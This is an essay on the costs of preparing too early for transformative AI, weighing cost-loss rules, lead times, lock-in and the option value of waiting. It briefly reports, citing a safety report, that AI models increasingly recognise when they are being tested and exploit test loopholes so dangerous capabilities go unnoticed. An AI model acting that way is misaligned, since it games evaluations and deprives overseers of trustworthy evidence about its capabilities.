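# The costs of preparing for transformative AI too early

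## What it means to prepare too early

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of scientific progress or by being able to take control from people. Some researchers and company leaders expect it within a few years, and they urge governments, companies, funders and individuals to prepare now by passing laws, protecting AI developers from theft and sabotage, paying for safety research and changing careers. Others expect it decades from now. If it arrives much later than the people preparing for it expected, some of their preparations will have been wasted, and some may have done harm.

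People in the field call a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive a timeline. A useful timeline is a probability distribution rather than a single year, with some chance for 2027, some for 2028, and some left over for the 2050s or for never. A short timeline puts much of the probability within the next few years. Anyone who has to plan needs the whole distribution, because someone whose median date is 2040 may still see a 10% chance of arrival in the next three years, and may reasonably do quite a lot to prepare for it.

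An early error means paying for preparation well before anyone needs it. A late error means that transformative AI arrives before the preparation is ready. Suppose a government begins building a secure computing centre in 2027 and needs three years to finish it. If transformative AI arrives in 2029, the centre is a year late, although the government started two years ahead. If it arrives in 2031, the timing was about right. If it arrives in 2045, the centre has needed staff and repairs for fifteen years, its equipment is long obsolete, and the government could have spent the money on something else in the meantime. The error is therefore the gap between when the preparation is ready and when someone needs it. Starting before the event is not in itself an error, since all useful preparation does so.

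That day also depends on what is supposed to arrive. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists several things that people measure when they talk about timelines, including the time until a system has some particular capability, until AI affects the physical world, until it has taken over AI research, and until a "point of no return" after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. An international treaty on AI has to be in force before the point of no return. A retraining scheme for office workers has to be ready when employers start replacing them, which could be years earlier or later, so the same course of events can make one of these precautions early and the other late.

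### Wrong forecasts, unneeded precautions and bad precautions

When a year predicted for transformative AI passes without it, critics will say that the people who prepared were wrong. They could mean that the forecast was wrong, that a sensible precaution turned out not to be needed, or that the precaution was a bad idea no matter when the technology arrives.

It can be hard to establish whether a forecast was wrong. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the nine predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027", where AGI means artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean essay on whether anyone can score this forecast, that Benaich attached no definition to it. Forecasts stated as probabilities are also hard to prove wrong. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November post from the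 forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. If 2028 begins without it, their forecast will not have failed, because they gave that outcome about even odds. They also assume in their prediction for AI research that nobody deliberately slows development down, so a successful pause would make the prediction look wrong without testing it.

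Forecasts also underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting geopolitical events), the general public and AI experts had all expected less than happened. Those who expected too much were mostly company leaders, and they were only slightly too optimistic, since what they announced for the next six months tended to take six to 18 months. An error of that size would make little difference to most precautions.

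Someone can judge the odds well and still take a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary, so an unneeded precaution is not the same as a wrong forecast. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It is still hard to tell how far practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, stop novices from doing so. If those obstacles turn out to have been enough, the safeguards will have prevented nothing, but adding them will still have been a defensible decision given what the companies knew.

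Other precautions fail no matter when transformative AI arrives. Bengio and colleagues also report that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so that dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed. A law that accepted one such test as sufficient proof of safety would protect people equally poorly whether transformative AI came in 2027 or 2047, because the flaw would lie in the law's design rather than in an assumption of short timelines.

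In practice the two kinds of failure are hard to separate, because people who act early usually know less about what works. Rushing probably makes a bad precaution more likely, and that added risk should count among the downsides of acting early.

### Jack Clark's two lists

In March 2025 Jack Clark, in *Import AI 405*, an issue of his newsletter, sorted precautions by how well they hold up if the expected date is wrong. Clark is a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and he was worried that powerful AI might arrive as soon as the end of 2026 or 2027. Until then, he wrote, he had advocated only what he called "no regret" actions, which are worth taking whether powerful AI arrives in 2030, 2035 or 2040:

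- building up organisations outside the AI companies that can measure and evaluate AI systems;
- getting governments to monitor the economy more closely, so that they can see changes that AI causes;
- investing in chip manufacturing and electricity generation;
- investing more in the security of the leading AI developers.

Clark thought these steps would almost certainly be inadequate if the short timelines were right. He named three stronger actions that people would probably regret if the timelines were wrong, and described the downsides of each.

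Extreme security at AI laboratories would make hacking and insider theft harder. It would also make life there "extremely unpleasant and annoying", in Clark's words, and slow technological progress. After some years, laboratories might find strict security so burdensome that they abandoned it. Compulsory third-party testing before a model's release would add friction to development and could provoke a political backlash. Clark saw a preview of that backlash in the 2024 dispute over SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. Dramatic public warnings about particular misuses might get policymakers' attention, but if the misuses did not follow, the person giving the warning would look like Chicken Little, and the audience would take later risks less seriously. Clark also mentions a risk unrelated to timing, which is that describing a misuse in detail may give someone the idea.

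Two of these costs go beyond waste because they can weaken later preparation. If laboratories drop strict security out of exhaustion, or officials stop listening after a warning that came to nothing, society may be less protected when transformative AI does come than if nobody had acted. By contrast, money spent on an unneeded evaluation team is gone, but its loss does not make the next team harder to hire.

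Clark offers the lists as judgements and doesn't estimate the costs, and the line between the lists is less clear than it looks. Laboratory security appears on both, as a moderate investment on one and an extreme regime on the other, so whether it is a regretted action depends on the amount. Investment in chips and electricity is no-regret only for people who want AI development to continue at full speed. Lifland and colleagues, who call for a pause or a substantial slowdown, could well regret new chip factories that helped transformative AI arrive sooner.

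People also have an incentive to warn dramatically. According to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* in Tom's Guide, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language partly to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously.

### The evidence dilemma

Clark was deciding what to campaign for. Governments face a similar choice with higher stakes, because they can compel people. Bengio and colleagues call it the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society vulnerable. Bengio and colleagues recommend no particular policy, and they think AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly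 slow or stop, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically.

The severity of the dilemma depends on how easily a government can repeal a measure and what it would learn by waiting. If a failed measure is easy to repeal, acting early does little harm, so most of the danger is that a measure will become entrenched. Waiting helps only if better evidence arrives, and Bengio and colleagues give reasons to doubt that it will: developers have incentives to withhold important information, and a model's results in pre-release tests do not reliably predict what it will do in real use.

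A dispute in November 2026 is an example. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks. They concluded that the company's AI progress was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping with the work. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could have helped competitors. OpenAI then published richer data about itself and found only a small increase on a similar measure. A policymaker who had waited until November for an answer would have had two conflicting ones and no way to check the more alarming one. Independent measurement, such as METR's, is on Clark's no-regret list, but so far the companies decide how much access such organisations get.

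### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The forecasts differ partly because they are about different milestones. Lifland and colleagues expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their 35–65% chance before 2028 is for a more advanced milestone, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 for AGI, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, from a panel surveyed in April and May 2026. Lee gives the panel's definition of AGI as AI that outperforms experts in the top tenth on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. In December 2024, 1,580 AI researchers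 answered a survey by the research group AI Impacts. They saw an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of machines being able to automate every occupation only by 2098. Those figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, which adds that the researchers who ran the survey cannot fully explain the 56-year difference.

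Differences in wording don't explain all of the disagreement, though. On capability alone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI looks at least as demanding as the institute's AGI, yet Lifland and colleagues think it about as likely as not before 2028, while the panel's median for AGI is more than twenty years later. Timing may explain some of that gap, since the panel answered half a year before METR's report, which Lifland and colleagues call the biggest single influence on their new forecast. The rest is disagreement about which evidence counts. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts of this kind extrapolate from tidy benchmark tasks, and that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show it handling much shorter tasks in real work. He also finds that the gap between forecast and practice is growing. Mowshowitz, who takes short timelines seriously, puts the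 chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Forecasters have also changed their minds quickly. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved director Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of software engineering at an AI company from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the November post brought the group's dates closer again. Hassabis told an interviewer in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away; by October 2026 he was saying 2028 or 2029. A precaution that takes two years to set up could look comfortably early on the older estimate and nearly too late on the newer one. This is perhaps the best argument for thezvi's test, which counts any plan as bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it has no fallback should 2027 pass without the crucial events.

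### Four costs and three views of them

Preparing too early can do harm in four main ways. First, it diverts money, careers and political support to work that is useful only if transformative AI arrives soon. The loss is the good that the best alternative would have done, which economists call the opportunity cost. Second, it can produce rules that are written before anyone knows what works and are then hard to remove, a problem known as lock-in. Third, it puts strain on people who believe they have only a few years and who work, save and plan their lives accordingly. Fourth, if sincere warnings prove to be false alarms because the events don't happen in the expected period, the people who gave them can lose credibility, and the public may ignore the next warning.

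People who accept that all four costs exist still disagree about how much weight to give them. Some think preparing too early is the less serious mistake, because society can recover from wasted money and clumsy rules but perhaps not from losing control of AI. Others would delay expensive or binding measures until there is better evidence, because measures taken without it tend to be poor and to last. A third view, which the philosopher Toby Ord connects with a broad distribution over arrival dates, is that nobody knows the date well enough to plan around a single one, so some effort should go to preparing for an early arrival and some to work that is useful only if there is more time.

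## The case that being early is the cheaper mistake

The view that preparing too early is the less serious mistake depends on an asymmetric loss, meaning that being late does more harm than being early by the same amount. Anyone facing such a loss should lean towards preparing early, and should expect to find, more often than not, that they prepared too soon.

### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists have long used a simple rule to decide when a forecast justifies protective action. Suppose a precaution costs C whether or not the bad event happens, and the event causes a loss L if nobody has taken the precaution. If the event has probability p, doing nothing costs pL on average. The precaution is worth taking when C is less than pL or, dividing both sides by L, when

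p > C/L.

The fraction C/L is the cost-loss ratio. A cheap precaution can be worth taking against a 2% chance of disaster, but an expensive one may not be justified if it only prevents a nuisance, even one that is 60% likely.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10 an hour, answering the boy's cry costs them $60. A wolf that kills three sheep at $200 each costs them $600. The ratio is 0.1, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Up to nine in ten alarms could then be false without leaving the villagers worse off than if they had stayed at work, but in the fable they lose patience after two or three false alarms.

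The boy's false alarm rate would reach its maximum of nine in ten only if, each time he shouted, he were barely sure enough to do so. But he would also shout when he was 50% or 90% sure. If his probabilities were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, Roulston and Smith's formula gives a false alarm rate of 45%.

Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, uses the same fable to defend people who warn about AI. If an attack does a hundred times as much harm as answering an alarm, she argues, up to ninety-nine false alarms are worth tolerating for each real one, because answering all hundred does no more harm than the attack would have done. Yet people treat a single warning that comes to nothing as shameful, and Grace thinks some who see real risks from AI keep quiet for that reason. Jack Clark's worry about looking like Chicken Little is an example. She replies that a warning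 about something terrible is worth giving even when the event is unlikely, so most good warnings will be about events that never happen.

Grace sees that this defence could excuse someone who raises any number of baseless alarms. She proposes keeping detailed records of people's predictions and scoring them. That would help, but slowly, because a calibrated forecaster who gives a hundred unrelated warnings, each at 1%, still has a 37% chance of seeing none of them come true. The public would need several hundred warnings to tell such a forecaster from someone raising baseless alarms, and transformative AI won't provide that many separate cases.

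The probability in the rule, p, is the chance of the loss that the precaution would prevent, which is smaller than the chance that transformative AI arrives. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it arrives within five years and, if it does, a 10% chance that it leads to a disaster the precaution would have prevented. Then p is 2%, and the precaution is worthwhile only if the disaster would cost more than fifty times as much as the precaution.

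### Evacuating Vesuvius

Volcanologists have applied the rule to decisions with many lives at stake. Evacuating a densely populated area is expensive, but Woo (2008) points out in *Probabilistic criteria for volcano evacuation decisions* that the harm to people may be far greater if officials give the order late or not at all. In *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, Marzocchi and Woo (2009) worked out an evacuation threshold for Mount Vesuvius, near Naples.

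Marzocchi and Woo put the economic cost of three months away from home at about €8,000 per person. To value a life, they looked at an Italian scheme that offered families €30,000 to leave the danger zone permanently. The average family has 3.5 people, so the offer was about €8,600 each to avoid a roughly 1% chance of dying in an eruption. This implies that the authorities would pay about €860,000 to save a life. They use €800,000 as a cautious minimum, so evacuating one person costs about 1% of the value of a life. Because a single avalanche of hot gas and ash would reach only part of the area, they assume that one evacuee in ten would owe their life to the order. Dividing 1% by one tenth gives a threshold of 10% for the probability of an eruption.

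Many volcanologists would hesitate to call for an evacuation at a 10% chance of eruption, because scientists consider that low confidence and don't want to be blamed for a false alarm. Marzocchi and Woo think this caution serves scientists better than the people living near the volcano. They cite Tungurahua in Ecuador, where volcanologists chose to issue an early alert in 1999. The alert led to a temporary evacuation and somewhat damaged their credibility.

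Cheaper precautions are justified at lower probabilities. Officials can put emergency services on alert or commandeer buses when an eruption is still too unlikely to justify evacuating anyone. Similarly, outside evaluation teams for AI could be justified at a probability much too low to justify extreme security at every laboratory.

In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Toby Ord compares governments facing AI to a mayor who hears that there is a 20% chance of the local volcano erupting next year. The mayor carries on as if it won't, because the experts also find "no eruption" credible. Ord calls this irresponsible, and by the Vesuvius calculation he is right, since 20% is twice the threshold. His own figure for transformative AI is lower, at about 20% within five years rather than one. The comparison supports taking a minority chance seriously, but it doesn't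 show which precautions that chance justifies. Working that out would require AI's equivalents of the €800,000 and the one evacuee in ten in the Vesuvius calculation, and nobody has good estimates of either.

### When to be ready

The cost-loss rule covers whether to take a precaution. People preparing for transformative AI also have to decide when to have it in place, which depends on how the damage from being late builds up.

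With some precautions, each year of delay adds roughly the same damage. A retraining scheme for office workers is one, since every year without it leaves another group of people without jobs or help. Let each year of being early cost a, let each year of being late cost b, and let F(t) be the probability that the need has arisen by date t. Now consider moving the readiness date back by a month. With probability 1 − F(t) the need has not arisen yet, and the delay saves a month's worth of a. With probability F(t) it has arisen, and the delay adds a month's worth of b. Postponing makes sense as long as a(1 − F(t)) is greater than bF(t). The best date is the one where they are equal, which gives

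F(t) = a/(a + b).

If being a year late is as bad as being a year early, the right-hand side is one half and the best date is the median. If being a year late is nine times as bad, then b = 9a, the right-hand side is one tenth, and the scheme should be ready by the 10th percentile of the forecast. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives the general result that, when the loss is lopsided in this way, the best single value to plan for is a percentile determined by how much worse one error is than the other. The choice of percentile can change the date a lot. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, but his 10th percentile is only about three years away.

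A planner who follows this rule with b = 9a will be early nine times in ten. The rule is meant to do this, so being visibly early by a year or two is no evidence that the planner misjudged anything.

Other precautions fail all at once. If AI passes the point of no return before a treaty is in force, signing the treaty a year later is no better than signing it ten years later. Suppose readiness costs a per year, and being unprepared when the moment comes costs a fixed amount L. Waiting one more year saves a. It also risks L, with a probability equal to the hazard rate, which is the chance that the event happens in the coming year given that it has not happened yet. It pays to be ready once the hazard rate reaches

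a/L.

This is the cost-loss rule again, with a year of readiness as the precaution.

If the hazard rate h is constant, Ord's one-in-five chance of arrival within five years implies a hazard of about 4.5% a year, since the chance that nothing has arrived by then is e^(−5h) = 0.8. Readiness now is worthwhile if being unprepared would cost more than a/0.045, or about 22 years of readiness. This is because the average wait at that hazard is 22 years, so the government should expect to pay for readiness for that long. A programme that costs $1 billion a year would therefore be worth running from today if its absence would cost more than about $22 billion when transformative AI arrived.

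The same calculation for other forecasts, counting 24 years to 2050, gives these break-even points:

| Chance of arrival | Hazard rate per year | Loss at which readiness pays today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 within five years | 13.9% | 7 years of readiness |
| 1 in 5 within five years | 4.5% | 22 years of readiness |
| 1 in 2 by 2050 | 2.9% | 35 years of readiness |
| 1 in 10 by 2050 | 0.4% | about 230 years of readiness |

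These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows L and Ord's one in five is a personal judgement. But the table helps to explain why people who favour acting early are often impatient with arguments about dates. Ord and someone who sees an even chance by 2050 would choose differently only if the loss from being unprepared equalled between 22 and 35 years of spending on readiness. If it equalled a hundred years, both should be ready now. This agreement depends on assuming a constant hazard rate. Someone who expects slow progress until the 2040s has a much lower hazard rate today and could reasonably wait.

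### What the rules assume

The rules assume that the precaution prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only a tenth, the loss has to be ten times larger to justify it, and the 22 years in Ord's case become about 220. Marzocchi and Woo accounted for this by counting only the evacuees whose lives the evacuation order would save. If they had assumed that it would save two in ten evacuees instead of one, their threshold would have fallen from 10% to 5%, so a guess about effectiveness can matter as much as the probability of an eruption.

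They also assume that the cost is bounded and that someone can estimate it. For Roulston and Smith's villagers, C is mostly the opportunity cost of an hour's work, and it ends when they go home. The cost of a law can continue for decades if the law becomes locked in. A restriction that handed the lead to a less careful developer could make the disaster more likely, and then C would have no obvious upper limit.

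Some people make the opposite mistake and treat the loss as infinite because human extinction is possible. That makes C/L zero, so every precaution passes, however little it helps, even contradictory ones such as pausing AI development and racing to finish first. The case for being early has to assume a loss that is very large but finite, because an infinite loss gives no way to choose between precautions.

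Grace's argument about ninety-nine false alarms also assumes that the villagers will run as fast for the hundredth cry as for the first. Roulston and Smith show that if people respond less as false alarms accumulate, the best threshold for warning can rise to many times the cost-loss ratio.

The ratio also depends on whose costs are counted. A shepherd who would lose everything may put the ratio at one in a hundred, while neighbours who own only a few of the sheep put it at one in ten. The neighbours may then be right to stop coming while the shepherd is still right to keep shouting. Something similar could happen between researchers who warn about AI and companies that have to pay for compulsory tests.

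### Waiting for a clear sign

Even with a large loss at stake, waiting would be sensible if a clear sign were going to come in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) is the classic argument that none will. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on how to keep advanced AI under control.

Yudkowsky begins with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10% of the time. In five of the eight groups of three students, nobody reported it. Each person looked to the others to judge whether this was an emergency and saw calm faces. Yudkowsky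 argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but people leave when it rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for getting up.

Yudkowsky expected that experts would always be able to argue about the signs of approaching AGI, and that no event short of AGI itself would make it socially safe to act. Some historical cases support him. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky wrote that if the people closest to the work could be so wrong, outsiders would do worse.

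Yudkowsky admits that people also said "fifty years" when the invention really was fifty years off. An expert's feeling that something is distant is therefore weak evidence about when it will arrive, which supports a broad forecast rather than an early one.

Yudkowsky had another reason to distrust confident talk of long timelines. At a conference where most of a panel of prominent AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far away, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One panellist said that AI would not reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of language understanding where recent scores were between 50 and 60%. A few months later, a new system reached about 70%. The prediction had not failed, but it already looked less safe. Yudkowsky asked how people who struggled to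 predict two years ahead could be sure about ten.

Events since 2017 fit his argument fairly well. He thought sceptics were waiting for signs such as an AI that seemed smart in conversation. Chatbots have arguably met that test, and experts' forecasts still differ by decades. The conflicting measurements that METR and OpenAI published in November 2026 are also what he would have called smoke. But heads of AI companies now say openly that AGI may be a few years away, so the embarrassment he thought held people back has clearly weakened.

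A reader's comment on the essay illustrates the point with a twenty-sided die. Someone rolling it until it shows a one should always expect to need twenty more rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds. Ord's figures work in nearly the same way. With a constant hazard of 4.5% a year, transformative AI would still seem 22 years away on average the day before it arrived, so anyone waiting for it to look close would wait too long.

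Yudkowsky objected to vague postponement. He repeated the computer scientist Stuart Russell's comparison that if astronomers saw that aliens would land in thirty years, nobody would shrug and say that thirty years is a long time. He thought people who wanted to wait should at least have a schedule of what to start and when, having noticed that people who planned to donate to his institute "next year" were often still planning to do so a year later. He advised anyone who meant to work on AI safety later to spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best plan they could and then publish it, however inadequate. His objection doesn't rule out a more disciplined kind of waiting, in which a government names the evidence that would make it act and prepares its response in advance. But he doubted that anyone would produce a convincing plan of that kind.

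### Lead times

Ord agrees that the uncertainty is very unlikely to be resolved before events arrive, and says only the crudest responses will be possible by then. Much useful preparation is slow. His examples include founding a research field, training students and rising through a large organisation, and he allows about five years for a book to be planned, written and published and to have an effect. He lists these partly to defend slow projects against people who think there is no time for them, but the long lead times are also a reason not to delay starting.

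By Ord's estimate, a five-year project that begins today has a 20% chance of finishing too late. The chance rises to about 23.5% if the project begins a year from now, and to about 27% if it begins in two years. The secure computing centre in the earlier example would not open until 2030, which is already too late for a government that wanted to be ready by Ord's 10th percentile.

If a precaution takes six months to set up, people can wait for a sign that transformative AI is close before starting, and it may still be ready in time. One that takes five years needs a sign five years ahead, and Yudkowsky thought that even well-informed people could rarely predict the timing of a big development with confidence more than a year or two in advance. If he is right, work on almost any precaution that takes longer than that has to begin while respectable experts still say it may be unnecessary.

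## The case for waiting until there is evidence

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, argues that governments should not regulate AI until people have enough experience of it to know what harm it does. In his essay for *The Digitalist Papers*, a 2024 collection on AI and democracy, he claimed that "it is AI regulation, not AI, that threatens democracy".

Cochrane made the argument again in July 2026, in response to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). This statement by a group of economists warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It urged policymakers to build institutions that would steer AI towards complementing people, and soon had nearly 2,000 signatories, according to Axios' *Top economists' AI warning* (2026). Cochrane objected that policymakers would be acting "before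 they have any idea what they're doing".

People who take this view mostly object to binding rules, not to all preparation. *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, by a long-time co-author of Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the letter's organisers, argues that economists should urgently study AI's effects and that society should get better at responding quickly. It rejects "upstream governance", meaning new rules and institutions for effects that nobody can yet describe. That position is compatible with much of Jack Clark's list of no-regret measures, such as closer monitoring of the economy.

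### Rules aimed at the wrong danger

In the early days of steam trains, the authorities worried that passengers would die from lack of oxygen at speeds above 20 miles an hour, but neglected the much more serious danger that the boilers could explode. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser tell this story in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* and ask whether lawmakers are about to repeat the mistake.

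Sooran's *Cochrane's Law* quotes Cochrane's claim that nobody has ever foreseen the social and political consequences of a new technology, from movable type to social media. Cochrane asks whether a safety regulator in 1910 could have written the rule book for the Boeing 737 without killing air travel. Engineers and officials made flying safe by learning from experience, and he expects AI to become safe the same way.

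Experience with AI already offers some support for waiting. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, point out that the first draft of the European Union's AI Act, in 2021, ran to over 100 pages without mentioning large language models. They also warn that a rule can block the solution to the problem it addresses. For example, they saw growing evidence that more complex AI models may be easier to understand and control. If so, a limit on model size, intended as a precaution, would keep developers away from the safer models. However, Bengio and colleagues reported that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes it less certain that more complex models are easier to understand and control.

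Cochrane draws a stronger conclusion from the history than it supports. At the end of his essay, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, he argues that if the consequences of AI are unforeseeable, the regulatory state can do nothing about them. This is a good objection to rules that depend on predicting a particular harm, but a weaker one to a requirement to report accidents, which is useful because nobody knows what will go wrong. His aviation example also relies on the fact that a plane crash leaves everyone else alive to learn from it, which may not be true of an AI accident.

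### Rules that outlast their reasons

Bryan and Teodoridis use nuclear power to show why a misdirected rule can be hard to replace. In the 1950s, researchers were working on dozens of reactor types that differed widely in safety and efficiency. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and its safety rules favoured the same designs. Light water reactors came to dominate the industry worldwide, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising design for either efficiency or safety. Engineers are only now returning to alternatives such as molten salt reactors.

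The regulators acted on the best information they had, but their rules stopped people from gathering more. Economists call this lost experimentation, and the loss is hard to measure because nobody knows how good the abandoned designs would have become.

Laws persist partly because people adapt to them. Dickinson and Frazier (2025) explain in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that companies reorganize around a new statute, and people who earn a living from compliance then have a reason to defend it. A bad rule can also spread. California's flammability standard for furniture effectively became a national one. Manufacturers met it with potentially toxic flame retardants, and people only later understood the harm to health.

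Established companies may also welcome rules that protect their investments from newcomers. In the Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now*, a 2026 podcast interview, Cochrane notes that AI developers have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on models and data centres, and that a new model is out of date within about six months. They would lose much of that money if newcomers could cheaply build on their work. Requiring a regulator's approval before a model is released would protect them, because a large company can more easily afford the lawyers and tests. Cochrane adds that officials with the power to approve chatbots would be tempted to censor the chatbots' answers.

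He and the other critics don't propose leaving harm unpunished. Dickinson and Frazier would rely mainly on the common law, under which people who suffer harm can sue and judges adapt old principles such as negligence to new facts. Bryan and Teodoridis would also rather make companies liable for harm than ban things in advance, except where a harm is specific, foreseeable and preventable.

However, the mere prospect of liability can also discourage experiments. The economist Joshua Gans cites research which found that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability law would be extended. Courts also act only after the damage is done, so they offer little protection against a disaster larger than any company could pay for. Dickinson and Frazier accept that new and systemic risks may need special laws, but they want those laws to be narrow and temporary.

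### The value of keeping a choice open

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the classic statement of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people could easily change its course but cannot tell which changes it needs. By the time they can tell, it is so embedded in the economy and daily life that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma, and the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe is a version of it.

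When a decision is hard to reverse, postponing it lets people learn more before they commit. Economists call this benefit the option value of waiting, and use it to calculate when it is better to wait.

Suppose a government is considering a rule that will cost society 10 in total and that nobody will be able to repeal. There is a 30% chance that AI will cause a particular harm, worth 50, which the rule would prevent. Acting now is worth

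0.3 × 50 − 10 = 5.

The cost-loss rule also favours acting, since the probability of 30% is above the ratio of 10 to 50, or 20%.

Now suppose that a year of research would settle whether the harm is real. If it isn't, the government never pays for the rule. If it is, the government adopts the rule a year late, by which time a share d of the preventable loss has already happened. Waiting is then worth

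0.3 × (50 × (1 − d) − 10) = 12 − 15d.

If none of the harm falls during the year, waiting is worth 12, compared with 5 for acting now. The difference of 7 is the 70% chance that the rule is unnecessary multiplied by the 10 it would cost. Waiting is better if 15d is less than 7, so d must be below about 0.47. A precaution can therefore pass the cost-loss test and still be worth postponing, because that test compares acting now with never acting.

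This depends on learning something. If the year brings no new evidence and the government then adopts the rule anyway, waiting is worth only 5 − 15d, which is less than 5 whenever any harm falls in the meantime. In practice, research might or might not settle the question. The more harm the delay allows, the better the chance of a clear answer has to be:

| Share of the preventable loss that falls during the year | Chance of a clear answer needed to justify waiting |
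|---|---|
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 21% |
| 20% | 43% |
| 30% | 64% |
| 40% | 83% |

If the hazard rate is constant, Toby Ord's forecast implies about a 4.4% chance that transformative AI will arrive in the coming year. If all the harm came at the moment of arrival, d would be about 0.044, and waiting would be worthwhile even if the year's research had only a one-in-ten chance of settling the matter. So someone can accept Ord's fairly short timeline and still have good reason to postpone an expensive, irreversible rule.

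With the same probabilities, and research certain to settle the question, waiting a year stops being worthwhile once the possible loss exceeds about 53 times the cost of the rule. In the example, the loss is only five times the cost. People who fear that humanity could lose control of AI have a much larger loss in mind, so they can use the same arithmetic and decide to act now.

The example also assumes that the government acts as soon as it knows the harm is real. If there were only a 40% chance that it would, waiting would be worth at most 4.8, slightly less than acting today. A reader of *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* raised this problem, complaining that Congress had done nothing about social media's harms to children after more than a decade. Cochrane told the Cato podcast that governments can respond to job losses in real time if they occur. His case for waiting depends on this,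 although he is otherwise sceptical of what governments can do.

### Applying the same logic to AI itself

In that example, the rule is irreversible. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies the logic of waiting to the technology instead. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, also signed the July 2026 statement.

In their model, an economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. If it does, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of chatbots in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

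Each year without a disaster makes one less likely to be coming. A planner who cares about the whole of society should let a sector switch when

gain this year > μ × λ × η × later loss.

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector would be stuck with the technology. The later loss is everything the sector would lose by being stuck. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the model with a μ of 20%, a λ of 5% a year and an η of 50%, so at the start the later loss is multiplied by 0.5%. This multiplier is small, but the later loss is large because it accumulates over decades and the damage in an affected sector is one to five times its output.

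Adoption is therefore very gradual. If the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, it should take about 40 years to spread to every sector. By the model's formula, no sector should switch for roughly the first 18 years, because the technology starts out no better than the old one and the risk falls slowly. After 20 years without a disaster, μ is still about 8%. Adoption speeds up later, once society is fairly sure the technology is safe.

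If the technology adds 1.8 points to growth instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. In the model, a more productive technology should spread more slowly because it does more damage when it goes wrong, and because rapid growth makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay hardly reduces the total benefit. Faster growth is a reason to wait only when the damage in a sector would exceed what the technology produces there; otherwise, it is a reason to adopt sooner.

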